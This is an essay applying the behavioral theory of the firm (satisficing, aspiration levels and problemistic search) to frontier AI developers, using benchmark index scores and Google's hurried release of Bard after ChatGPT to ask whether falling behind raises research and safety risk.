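# Aspiration levels and risk-taking among competing AI developers: the behavioral theory of the firm applied to the AI race

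## Satisficing and the behavioral theory of the firm

The behavioral theory of the firm describes how companies make decisions about prices, output and the use of their resources. The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March developed it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and published it in 1963 as *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They saw a company as more like a group of managers trying to meet a target, whereas most economists at the time treated it as a single decision-maker that knows its options and picks the most profitable one. In their theory, managers compare the company's results with an aspiration level, the result that they think separates success from failure. When results fall short, managers look for a remedy, and they mostly stop looking once results are above that level again.

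Scholars have since used the theory to study research spending, acquisitions, expansion into new markets and corporate fraud. It may also apply to the few companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies watch each other closely, and outsiders worry about what one of them might do if it fell behind. Whether such a company would take more risks depends partly on how companies make decisions, which economists were debating long before the AI industry existed.

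### What a maximizing firm would have to know

The objections to the profit-maximizing firm go back to Herbert Simon, a colleague of Cyert and March at Carnegie. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes a field study he made in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and seemed to agree on what they were for, yet they fought constantly over how to divide the money between upkeep of the grounds and supervision of play. The solution in Simon's economics textbooks was to move money from one use to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. The officials couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of supervision produced. The two departments also disagreed about what a playground was, since one saw a green space in a gray city and the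 other saw a place where children played under adult guidance.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) extended this kind of observation into a general criticism of the usual rules of rational choice. Those rules require the chooser to know what could follow from each option, put a value on every possible outcome and rank those values consistently. The most common rule also requires the chooser to attach a probability to each outcome. Simon knew of no evidence that people make these calculations, or could make them, when facing choices of any complexity.

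Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic, provided its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand. On this view, if firms behave as if they maximized profit, it hardly matters how they actually make decisions. Simon answered in his lecture that other decision rules also yield the predictions economists usually cite. Gary Becker, himself a champion of the classical theory, had shown that demand curves would slope downward under many such rules, since a price rise shrinks what a household can afford whatever rule it follows. Simon allowed that the classical theory might serve well enough for stable economies close to competitive equilibrium. He thought the case for replacing it was strongest where firms face real uncertainty and must try to outguess a few rivals, as AI developers appear to.

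### Stopping at good enough

Simon replaced the calculation with satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping. He described the procedure in 1955 without naming it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) point out in *Satisficing* that he introduced the word a year later, in a paper about a very simple organism that keeps itself alive by a rule of this sort.

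Suppose that a searcher will accept any offer worth at least 6, and that offers worth 4, 7 and 9 arrive in turn. She rejects the 4 and takes the 7, ending her search before the 9 arrives. If the 9 had come before the 7, she would have taken the 9. With a standard of 8, she would have waited for the 9 in either case. With a standard of 10, she would have rejected all three offers. Simon supposed that a searcher in that position gradually lowers her standard, and that a searcher who easily finds acceptable offers raises hers. A company that searches this way adopts the first adequate idea it finds, which may be much worse than the best one available.

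An obvious objection is that people who would accept 7 would still rather have 9. Simon answered this with the example of a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The man would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he may have to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next one. In that case he can't compare the offers, and can only judge each one against the price he considers acceptable.

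Satisficing is still easy to confuse with maximizing when each look has a cost, because a maximizer will then also stop early. Economists have studied this kind of search since 1961, when George Stigler analyzed the purchase of a second-hand car. Stigler's buyer keeps looking until the cost of one more look equals the gain he can expect from it. Unlike a satisficer, he computes his threshold for stopping from the costs and odds of searching further.

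The same three values show how. Say that each new offer is equally likely to be worth 4, 7 or 9, that offers keep coming, and that each further look costs 1. The best threshold, R, is the value at which another look is worth exactly what it costs:

cost of a look = average of max(offer − R, 0)

The term on the right is the average improvement over R, counting an offer below R as no improvement. If R is 6.5, an offer of 4 brings no gain, a 7 brings 0.5 and a 9 brings 2.5. The average is 1, which equals the cost of a look, so 6.5 is the best threshold. The maximizer therefore rejects the 4 and takes the 7, as the satisficer did. If the cost of a look falls to 0.5, the best threshold rises to 7.5, and the maximizer passes up the 7 and waits for a 9. The satisficer with a standard of 6 still stops at 7, because nothing has happened yet to raise it.

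Simon himself had worked out a calculation of this type in the appendix to his 1955 paper. The best acceptance price for a house on any given day is the average price the seller can expect if he doesn't sell that day and sets his later acceptance prices optimally. He can find it by working backward from the last day, when he'll take whatever he is sure to get. Simon then pointed out that this method requires almost complete knowledge of the odds of every offer on every later day. A seller without that knowledge will start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

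Some sellers do behave like this. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car pricing that two of them conducted. Nearly all the dealers in it set a starting price, held it for a fixed period and then cut it, usually by a predetermined margin, until the car sold. As a result, two nearly identical cars on the same lot carry different prices simply because one has been there longer, which would be hard to explain if each dealer worked out the best price for each car. An equilibrium model, in the optimizing tradition, fits the market's average price and the spread of prices well, but unlike the rule of thumb, it doesn't capture how dealers change their prices over time. The dealers still responded to their surroundings, cutting prices sooner where competition was denser.

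Simon conceded that, in the long run, a satisficer whose standard adapts to experience might make the same choices as an optimizer with search costs. The two accounts predict different choices when conditions change faster than standards do, so a settled industry is a poor place to tell them apart.

### From one searcher to a whole company

March and Simon brought these ideas into the study of organizations in *Organizations* (1958). They compared searching a haystack for its sharpest needle with searching for one sharp enough to sew with, and argued that organizations nearly always do the second. Cyert and March then directly challenged economists' theory of the firm. The three men shared a broad dissatisfaction with neoclassical economics, the standard theory of rational individuals and markets. According to *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009), they felt that the theory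 gave too little weight to institutions, the limits of human thinking, mistakes, foolishness and scarce attention.

Cyert and March doubted that firms pursue maximum profit. A real company also has goals for production, inventory, sales and market share, different people inside it care about different goals, and managers typically want a satisfactory profit rather than the largest possible one. Cyert and March also doubted that firms have the knowledge that the textbook theory requires, because gathering information takes time and money. They thought the textbook firm had hardly anything in common with a real one, since it had almost no internal structure, no problems of control and no standard procedures.

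They replaced it with four working ideas. Quasi-resolution of conflict means that a company never fully settles the disagreements among its departments, but lives with them by giving each department its own targets and attending to goals one at a time. Avoidance of uncertainty means that managers avoid forecasts where they can and rely on standard procedures, short-term feedback and negotiated agreements. Problemistic search starts when a company falls short of a goal and ends when it finds a remedy. Organizational learning means that a company adjusts its goals, its attention and its ways of searching based on experience. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a simple form of this, in which an organization becomes more likely to use routines associated with hitting a target and less likely to use those associated with missing it.

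For competition, problemistic search is the most important difference between the behavioral theory and the older one. A maximizer already searches as much as is worthwhile, so a bad year changes what he does only if it changes what he believes about the market. In Cyert and March's account, the bad year itself prompts managers to start searching. Two companies with the same prospects could therefore behave quite differently if one had just missed its target and the other had just met it.

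### Two kinds of risk and an argument about AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. There are few such companies. They spend enormous sums training models whose abilities they can't fully predict, and each can see roughly how its models compare with the others'. At any given time most of them are laggards, meaning their best result is below the leader's.

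When asking whether laggards take more risk, it helps to separate two meanings of the word. Research risk is the spread of possible results, good and bad, from a research or product bet. Suppose one project will raise a model's test score by between 8 and 12 points, and another is equally likely to raise it by 20 points or not at all. Both have an average gain of 10 points, but the second carries far more research risk. Safety risk is the chance that a model harms people during development or after release. Management researchers usually mean research risk when they write that a firm takes risks, while most public worry about AI concerns safety risk.

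Research risk and safety risk can move separately. A developer that tries a new training method and fails may lose only money and time. Conversely, a developer could release a familiar kind of model without the usual testing, which would increase safety risk but barely change research risk. Evidence that struggling companies make bolder research bets therefore does not by itself show that they endanger anyone.

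With those terms in hand, the worry about AI companies that fall behind can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Developers judge themselves by aspiration levels set largely by rivals.
2. A shortfall, meaning a result below the aspiration level, sets off search.
3. Search after a shortfall favors options with more research risk.
4. More research risk brings more safety risk.

Therefore falling behind makes AI development more dangerous.

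The first two premises apply Cyert and March's theory fairly directly, though "largely" in the first is an addition, since a company can also measure itself against its own past. The third goes further than they did, because a company that searches may simply copy what the leader did, which could well be its least risky option. The fourth is a claim about AI and how developers test it rather than part of the theory of the firm, so evidence from other industries can support it only indirectly.

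The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it fails. If a laggard responds to a shortfall by cutting its safety testing short, development becomes more dangerous even though nobody has tried anything new in the laboratory. A policy aimed at bold research would not address the danger from hurried releases.

In an optimizing race model, each firm picks the research effort that maximizes its expected payoff, given its rivals' choices. In some of these races, a gamble may be the best move for a firm that is behind, so a laggard's risk-taking would not prove Cyert and March right. A change in a company's behavior as it crosses its own aspiration level, while its prospects barely change, would be stronger evidence for their theory.

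No published study appears to have fitted the behavioral theory to data on AI developers. This would be hard because there are few companies, most of them young, and outsiders seldom learn what targets their managers have set. The case for the four premises therefore rests on findings from other industries and from experiments, and on recorded episodes at the AI companies.

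## Aspiration levels and what counts as falling behind

An aspiration level is the lowest performance that a company's managers consider satisfactory, so a company can do very well by most people's standards and still fall short of it. Whether an AI developer counts as falling behind therefore depends on how its managers set that level, and under premise 1 they base it largely on their rivals.

### How a company revises its goal

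Cyert and March thought that managers revise a goal a little at a time, using three numbers they already have:

new goal = a₁ × old goal + a₂ × own last result + a₃ × comparable firms' last result

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. The company's historical aspiration comes from its own past, and its social aspiration comes from the results of a group of comparable firms that researchers call the reference group.

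A large a₁ makes the goal slow to change. Suppose managers ignore other firms, so a₃ is zero, and results settle 10 points below the goal. If a₁ is 0.8, the shortfall shrinks to 8 points after one revision and 6.4 after two. If a₁ is 0.4, it shrinks to 4 and then to 1.6. In both cases the company gets used to its poorer results, and the shortfall eventually fades even though the results have not improved.

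Comparison with other firms stops it from fading completely. Suppose that a company and its reference group both keep getting the same results, period after period. Setting the new goal equal to the old one in Cyert and March's rule gives the shortfall that remains:

lasting shortfall = a₃ ÷ (a₂ + a₃) × (comparable firms' result − own result)

If a₂ equals a₃, a company that stays 3 points behind its reference group also stays 1.5 points below its own aspiration level. Premise 1 therefore affects how long a laggard remains under pressure, because a company that judged itself only by its own past performance would soon stop falling short of its aspirations.

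### OpenAI in November 2025

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to apply the rule to an AI developer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into one score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

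OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the models score 150.3 and 153.1 respectively. (An earlier edition had 150.5 and 153.4, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive.) OpenAI was then slightly ahead of its own past performance but 2.8 points behind its best rival.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what weights its managers use, or whether they think in these terms at all. For illustration, take weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, an old goal of 150, and the best rival as the only comparable firm:

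0.4 × 150 + 0.3 × 150.3 + 0.3 × 153.1 = 151.0

OpenAI's best model was 0.7 points short of that goal. The shortfall is only a quarter of Google's lead because the rule gives most of the weight to OpenAI's own record. Twenty-three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155.1. Applying the rule again with these weights raises the goal to 152.9, so OpenAI would have gone from below its goal to 2.2 points above it in that time.

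These margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% intervals for GPT-5 Pro (148.9 to 152.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (151.3 to 155.1) overlap.

A developer that keeps up with the field will rarely fall short of its own past performance. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points a quarter. Suppose a developer improves at that rate, ignores its rivals and revises its goal every quarter, with a weight of 0.4 on the old goal and 0.6 on its last result. Its goal will settle almost 6 points below its latest score. It could still fall short if it expected the same rate of improvement every year and progress slowed. Otherwise, it could fall short in capability only against rivals or against a target that managers set in some other way. This gives premise 1 some indirect support, but it doesn't show what managers actually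 look at.

Cyert and March's rule also does not specify which number should represent "comparable firms". Epoch's scores for the best models available in November 2025 show that this choice could easily have determined whether OpenAI counted as behind.

| Standard for OpenAI's 150.3 | Level | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Its own previous best (GPT-5) | 150.0 | 0.3 ahead |
| Average of Google, Anthropic and xAI | 149.0 | 1.3 ahead |
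| The same average with Meta added | 145.0 | 5.3 ahead |
| Best rival (Google) | 153.1 | 2.8 behind |
| Rank | second | passes "top two", fails "first" |
| An invented fixed target | 152.0 | 1.7 behind |

Meta's best model on the index scored only 133.0 at the time, so adding Meta to the reference group lowers the average by 4 points. A manager who wanted reassurance could have counted Meta as a competitor.

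### Blending the standards or keeping them apart

Management researchers face the same choices when they study firms from outside. They seldom see a company's targets, so they usually calculate an aspiration level from published results, but they disagree about how. Some combine the company's past results and its rivals' results into one number, as Cyert and March did. Others calculate a historical aspiration from the company's past and a social aspiration from its rivals, then measure the company's distance from each. A third method assumes that the company switches between the two: a firm below the average of its peers aims for that average, while a firm above it aims to improve on its own last result. Philip Bromiley and Jared Harris compared these measures in 2014.

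The dispute would matter little if a company's response were proportional to its shortfall, because researchers would then find the same behavior with either method. Suppose the company responds with strength b₁ to the gap from its own past and b₂ to the gap from its rivals. The two responses add up to a response of strength b₁ + b₂ to a single gap, measured from an average of the two standards weighted in the ratio b₁ to b₂.

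Cyert and March, however, expected behavior to change at the aspiration level. A blended goal has one such threshold, while separate goals have two. Under the blended goal calculated above, OpenAI was 0.7 points short in November 2025 and had a mild reason to search. With separate goals and the best rival as the social benchmark, it was 2.8 points short of its social goal but had passed its historical one. If it used the switching method with the average of Google, Anthropic and xAI, it was above that average, so it only had to beat its own last result and had no need to react to Google.

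The evidence from other industries is a little harder to interpret than it seems, because the finding that firms below their aspiration level take more risk depends partly on which firms the researcher's formula places below that level.

### Beating the average, beating most rivals, or meeting a fixed standard

Researchers in this tradition rarely distinguish wanting to do better than average from wanting to rank highly. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple model that the difference can matter a great deal.

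In their model, many people or firms each hold one option worth something between 0 and 1. Anyone whose last result fell below the aspiration level drops the option and picks another at random. At the end of each period every option has a probability q of drawing a new value, so a high q means a turbulent environment. Denrell and colleagues ask which aspiration level, if everyone shared it, would bring the highest average result in the long run. They get a different answer for each kind of standard:

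best fixed standard = 1 ÷ (1 + √q)

best standard relative to the average = the average itself, whatever q is

best rank standard = beat a share 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + √q) of the others

When q is 0.01, the best fixed standard is 0.91, and the best rank standard is to beat 9% of the others. When q is 0.25, the best fixed standard is 0.67, and the best rank standard is to beat 33%. Setting a standard of beating the average doesn't require knowing q. If the level is right, all these standards give the same average result, 1 ÷ (1 + √q).

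Denrell and colleagues explain why aiming to beat only 9% of the others can work so well. The worst performers search until they overtake someone, who then becomes one of the worst and starts searching. The performance needed to stay out of the bottom group rises steadily, while few people search at any one time. This helps because a search is a random pick, worth only 0.5 on average in the model. In a turbulent environment, though, so many good options turn bad each period that more people have to search at once.

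If q is 0.25 and people are satisfied only when they beat 99% of the others, the formula gives an average result of 0.504. This is hardly better than choosing blindly, because almost everyone is dissatisfied and people keep abandoning good options.

An AI developer keeps its last model when it searches, so the damage would presumably be smaller for it. The contrast between the kinds of standard still held when Denrell and colleagues let searchers return to earlier options. It did not hold for some distributions in which a few options are vastly better than the rest. With these distributions, a demanding rank standard can work well in a calm environment, because a few great finds make up for many failed searches. AI research might have such a distribution if new training methods occasionally brought huge advances.

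Denrell and colleagues mostly asked which standard would serve a whole group best, rather than which one its members adopt. On the second question, they cite a 2018 study by Tarakci and colleagues, who found that middle managers' willingness to look for new strategic ideas depended more on how they compared with colleagues than on their own past performance. This fits premise 1, although competing companies may behave differently from managers in one firm. Denrell and colleagues' model keeps aspirations fixed, whereas other simulations let them adapt.

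### When the lead keeps moving

A developer that measures itself against the best rival sets a demanding standard, because only one company meets it at any moment. The leader has also changed often. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, Epoch had counted 17 leading models since GPT-4, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

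The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times. That figure counts changes between models, and several of them replaced a model from the same company. In Epoch's September table, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. From the release of Claude 3 Opus to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, OpenAI led for about 80% of the days, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%, while Meta and xAI never led.

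If all five companies used the best rival as their standard, Meta and xAI would have fallen short of it the whole time. A constant shortfall can't explain why a company gambled in one month and not in another, but the size of the gap might. Meta's new model trailed the leader by 11.6 points in April 2025 and by 6.0 points in April 2026, so a best-rival standard would have put Meta under less pressure in 2026. OpenAI is the more useful test case because it lost the lead five times and regained it four times.

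It is sometimes hard to tell which developer is ahead. When Fable 5 came out, the news site ProPakistani reported that it led Epoch's index with 161, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Another edition of the index has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, and the September edition has Fable 5 ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. The order changed only because Epoch re-estimated the two models' scores. Epoch warns that its count of leaders includes gains too small to be statistically significant, and that some leads would last longer if those gains were excluded. A sensible manager would probably ignore a gap of less than a point, but headlines about a new leader could still bring pressure from investors and staff.

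### Which result managers watch

Benchmarks are an attractive measure of success because they are public and apply to every company, but they become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark and notes that scores near 0% or 100% hardly distinguish one model from another.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test and a rival 3 index points better scores 65%, on a curve with the shape Epoch uses but an invented slope. Once both models are 20 points more capable, they score 98.2% and 99.0% on the same test. The rival is still 3 index points ahead, but its lead on the test has shrunk from 15 percentage points to less than one, and a few faulty questions could hide it. A developer that was behind and relied on that benchmark would think it had caught up.

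Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Developers can train their models to do well on particular tests, and Epoch acknowledges that it overestimates some models as a result. It suspects this happens more with models that anyone can download. If so, the developers of those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

Whether a developer counts as behind can also depend on the test, since different tests can produce different leaders in the same month. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second on its general index in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although Astra came first in its tests of robotics and 3D design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues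 (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers commercially valuable fields such as chip design and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering.

OpenAI preferred a test on which it led. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

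The companies compare prices too. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reported that Anthropic had priced its new models 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then priced that model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% below it too. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, though it could have planned the cut earlier.

All this makes it hard to believe that developers ignore one another. It is weaker evidence about their aspiration levels, because a comparison in a launch announcement is partly advertising. The managers who approved it may judge themselves by something else, such as the number of users or this year's revenue. They may also have set a date by which they want an AI system that can do research on its own. Such a date is fixed, so a company that misses it falls further behind schedule every day, even if its rivals are doing worse.

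Each of these goals can have its own reference point. A company might compare its models with Google's and its revenue with what it promised investors. It could also take its safety standards from its rivals, which would make safety another goal with its own aspiration level. In Cyert and March's theory, managers attend to goals one at a time, so a company may be ahead on most goals and still act as if it were behind because its managers are focused on one it has missed.

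### Choosing the reference point afterwards

There are so many standards that an outsider who picks one after seeing what a company did can explain any behavior. In December 2025, an outsider could have explained a wild gamble by OpenAI by noting that it was 2.8 points behind Google, or explained business as usual by noting that it was ahead of its own past and of the average rival. OpenAI in fact declared an internal emergency that month, which in hindsight makes the best-rival standard look like the obvious choice.

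The risk that a false explanation will fit the facts by luck grows with the number of combinations. Five reference points and four goals give 20 possible explanations. If all 20 were false, and each had an independent 5% chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one would fit would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The combinations overlap in practice, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but still too high for a good fit to be strong evidence.

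This is a serious objection to explaining single episodes, but a researcher can avoid it by choosing the reference point first. Budgets, bonus plans and internal memos from before the episode may show which result managers were watching. In industries with many firms, researchers can estimate the weights from some companies and test whether those weights predict what the others do. That isn't practical with only a handful of AI developers.

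We can still look for cases where the standards give different results. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI was ahead of its own past performance on Epoch's index but behind Google. Its alarm afterwards suggests that it didn't judge its models only by its own history. This doesn't show that it judged them against the best rival, since a fixed target or worry about losing users could have caused the same alarm.

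A developer that cares about its distance from the best rival should react more strongly the further ahead that rival gets, while one that cares only about being first should react much the same to any loss of the lead. In Epoch's September table, five models took the lead from OpenAI, by margins of 0.3 points (Claude 3 Opus), 1.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 2.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 2.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) and 0.8 (Fable 5). A fair test would compare OpenAI's behavior after each loss of the lead, using the scores its managers could see at the time, since Epoch calculated some of the scores in its table years later.

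## Problemistic search after a shortfall

Under premise 2, managers start to search for a remedy once they see that their company's results are below their aspiration level. Much of what Cyert and March wrote about problemistic search concerns where managers look. They expected managers to start near the symptoms of the problem and the company's current practices.

### How the search proceeds

Cyert and March described problemistic search as motivated, simple-minded and biased. It is motivated in that a particular problem prompts it. A company that meets all its goals has no reason to search in this sense, although it may still run a research department as a matter of routine.

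Problemistic search is simple-minded because managers begin with a simple idea of cause and effect. They look near the symptom, so if sales fall, they start with the sales department. They also look near what the company already does, and prefer adjusting the current product to replacing it.

If solutions close to current practice fail, managers consider less familiar ones. They also turn to what Cyert and March called vulnerable parts of the organization, such as departments that have spare resources or can't easily show what they contribute. Research departments often have trouble showing their contribution. A safety team at an AI company might too, because its work rarely raises sales or test scores.

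The searchers' training and hopes bias the search. An engineer tends to find a technical fault where a marketer finds bad advertising, and both expect too much of the remedies they like. Departments with different interests slant the information they pass on. Cyert and March also noticed that managers with a pet project, such as expanding their own department or cutting costs in someone else's, look for a problem it could solve. A change made after a shortfall may therefore be one that somebody had already wanted for years.

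This order of search can lead a company to unfamiliar options even if its managers never become any fonder of risk. Suppose a company tries three nearby remedies before it looks further, and each has an independent chance p of closing the gap:

chance of having to look further = (1 − p)³

If the gap is small and p is 0.5, the chance is 12.5%. If the gap is large and p is 0.1, it is 73%. A company that is far behind will usually end up trying something unfamiliar because the familiar remedies are too weak. If managers also come to prefer risk after a loss, as some theories hold, that would add to the effect.

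### More search, more change and more risk

Researchers can rarely watch managers look for ideas, so they often use research spending as a stand-in for search, or they record what the company eventually did, such as launching a product or buying another firm. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023), in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search*, object that this confuses search with change. A company may examine a dozen possible acquisitions and buy one or none, so an outsider who sees only the purchase learns little about where the company looked.

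A company can search more without taking more risk. Suppose a laggard increases the number of teams looking for ways to improve its model from four to twelve. If it adopts none of their ideas, it has searched more but hasn't changed. If it adopts a training method that the leader has already shown to work, it may change a great deal while taking little research risk. A company can also take more risk without searching more, by approving a long shot that it turned down last year.

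Some companies respond to a shortfall by imitating others. Park found in 2007 that firms performing worse than their peers moved their strategies closer to their peers'. Miller and Chen found in a 1994 study of airlines that poor performance typically led to tactical changes such as new prices or an advertising campaign. Neither response is very risky. Premise 2 could therefore be true of AI developers even if premise 3, which says that they favor options with more research risk, were false.

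The more distant a search is, the riskier it tends to be. Keil and colleagues distinguish search in unfamiliar technology from search outside the organization, and call both kinds distal. People can judge familiar technology more easily, and a company has more control over work done by its own staff. Distal search may lead to more original products, but it is also more likely to fail. However, a developer that licensed a proven method from a competitor would be going outside the company to reduce its risk.

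### What studies of other industries have found

There is a lot of evidence that companies act after a shortfall. *Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) counts well over 200 studies, most of which measure performance by profitability. Companies whose profits were below their aspiration level spent more on research, launched products, invested in assets or changed their alliances.

The pattern has exceptions. Later researchers cite *Renewing Research on Problemistic Search* (2018), a review by Posen, Keil, Kim and Meissner, as showing that findings on problemistic search are inconsistent. *Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis of 205 studies, cites work in which firms below their aspiration level responded less instead of more. It also finds that leaders' experience and expertise affect how a firm responds to a shortfall, so two AI developers that are equally far behind might react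 differently because of who runs them.

Posen and his co-authors wanted researchers to give managers' thinking a larger place in the theory and to study search as a process, according to the University of Zurich, where two of the review's authors worked. Both suggestions address a weakness in studies that compare a firm's profits in one year with its actions in the next. Such studies leave out everything that managers noticed, considered and rejected in between.

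There is much less evidence about where companies search. Greve calls the evidence for simple-minded search "remarkably limited" outside a few cases with narrow goals. In those cases, such as firms changing their market position after losing market share or improving safety after accidents, the remedy is so obvious that almost any theory would predict it. Many other studies find that companies mostly search close to what they already do. But those studies usually cover all of a company's search, including routine research, and companies may prefer nearby search simply because it tends to be more efficient.

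Greve's *Where to Search?* (2018) notes that most researchers study goals too broad to point to any particular remedy. A fall in profits could justify a new product, a merger or layoffs. An AI developer's goals may be more specific. If users complain that a chatbot is slow, its managers know roughly where to look for a fix.

Some findings do support the idea that search widens. Greve cites research in which pharmaceutical companies moved from nearby to distant search when their research progressed slowly, as Cyert and March would have expected. But search need not go through every stage in order. In an experiment Greve also cites, people with severe shortfalls searched distant options before exhausting nearby ones.

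Keil and colleagues followed drug companies from 1993 to 2021 to see what else affects how far companies search from their existing work. They treated the success rate of late-stage clinical trials as a company's primary goal and the success rate of early-stage trials as a secondary one. When late-stage success was below the aspiration level, companies became more likely to choose drug candidates for diseases they hadn't worked on and candidates from outside the company, but only if early-stage success was also below its aspiration level. The effect reversed if early-stage trials were going well.

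They attribute the reversal to managers' wish to think well of themselves. A manager with one good result and one bad one can dwell on the good one and keep relying on the skills and technology that seem to have produced it. If managers at AI companies think the same way, a developer whose model has fallen behind but whose user numbers are excellent would stay close to what it knows. It would be most likely to try something unfamiliar when both its model and its user numbers were disappointing.

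Experiments can measure search more directly. In *Two Cheers For Diversity*, Banerjee, Lampel and Bhalla (2019) had teams repeatedly work out the digits of a number string by applying two simple rules. The teams didn't know that a hidden rule would make the work vastly faster. Control teams saw only their own results. The researchers told the remaining teams that they were doing poorly compared with other teams, regardless of their actual results. Among the control teams, 28% found the hidden rule, compared with 87% of the teams told they were doing poorly.

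Since the bad news was unrelated to a team's performance, the difference is good evidence that an unfavorable comparison prompts search. But the 28% of control teams that found a distant solution are hard to reconcile with a strict version of Cyert and March's theory, because no one had told them they were behind. Banerjee and colleagues argue that every organization contains some people who search widely from the start, and that a shortfall increases their number. The teams gave up very little to look for the hidden rule, though, so the experiment can't show that people would take an expensive gamble for the same reason.

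### Beliefs as a rival explanation

When the teams in that experiment learned that other teams were doing much better, they also learned that there was probably a better way to do the task. Even a rational team that didn't care about its rank would have had a reason to look for it.

This ambiguity is central to a rival account of search. Keil, Posen and Workiewicz's *Aspirations, Beliefs and a New Idea* (2023) distinguishes the usual model, in which a shortfall triggers search, from a second model, also from the Carnegie tradition. In the second model, search depends on how promising managers believe the available options are and how hard those options are to evaluate.

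The two models can predict different behavior after the same result. Suppose a developer's managers expect a gain of 10 points from their usual training method and 8 from a new one, and are satisfied with anything above 4. The usual method then brings a gain of 5. This meets their aspiration level, so a shortfall can't prompt a search. But if they move their estimate of the usual method halfway toward the latest result, they now expect 7.5 from it, which is less than the 8 they expect from the new method, so they have a reason to try the new one.

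Good results can also encourage search. A successful small trial of the new method may both improve the company's performance and persuade managers that the method is worth exploring further. Using computer simulations, Keil, Posen and Workiewicz show that such beliefs may explain why some firms search more as their performance improves, both below and above the aspiration level. Empirical researchers often find this pattern, which the usual model does not easily explain. The three researchers combine that model with the belief-based account in a larger model that covers both the discovery and the evaluation of options, and use it to work out which conditions in a firm and its surroundings favor each account.

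For AI developers, the two causes usually occur together. When a rival releases a better model, every other developer falls further behind and also learns that a better model is possible. Cases with only one cause would be more informative. If a developer's own training run fails while its rivals make no progress, it has a shortfall but no new reason to believe in anyone else's method. If a leader reads about a rival's promising technique, it has a new reason to believe in that technique but is still ahead.

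### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later, Nico Grant and Cade Metz of The New York Times reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022) that Google's management had declared an emergency. Relying on an internal memo and a recording, they wrote that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of several groups. Google had reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other divisions to help develop and release AI products. Pichai later questioned whether he had issued a "code red" himself and suggested that others had used the phrase in emails.

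A month later, Grant described internal Google slides in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (2023). The company planned to show more than 20 new products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. It would create a fast-track review to get quicker approval from the employees who check whether its AI is fair and ethical, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept when releasing the technology.

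Google's response was local in its technology. It based its new chatbot, Bard, on a smaller version of LaMDA, a language model built for conversation that it had presented in 2021. Google had hesitated to release such a system partly because false answers could damage its reputation. In December 2022, the symptom of the shortfall was that the public could use OpenAI's chatbot but not Google's, and the nearest remedy was to release something Google already had.

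Google's response was still less cautious than its earlier practice. If Google carried out the plan on the slides, it increased safety risk without doing the bold research that premise 3 describes.

There is some evidence that Google accepted more risk after its shortfall. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 2023. In *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard before its release had complained that it gave false and sometimes dangerous advice. They also reported that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard wasn't ready. She replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone, and that she had corrected the evaluation and added more risks to it before senior managers decided. Google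 described Bard as an experiment and kept it separate from its search engine, which limited the risk to its main product.

Google made a bigger change in April 2023, when it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Bard had received poor reviews from many reviewers, so the timing fits a search that widens after the first remedy disappoints. Some managers may also have favored the merger long before ChatGPT, which would make it an example of the pet projects Cyert and March described.

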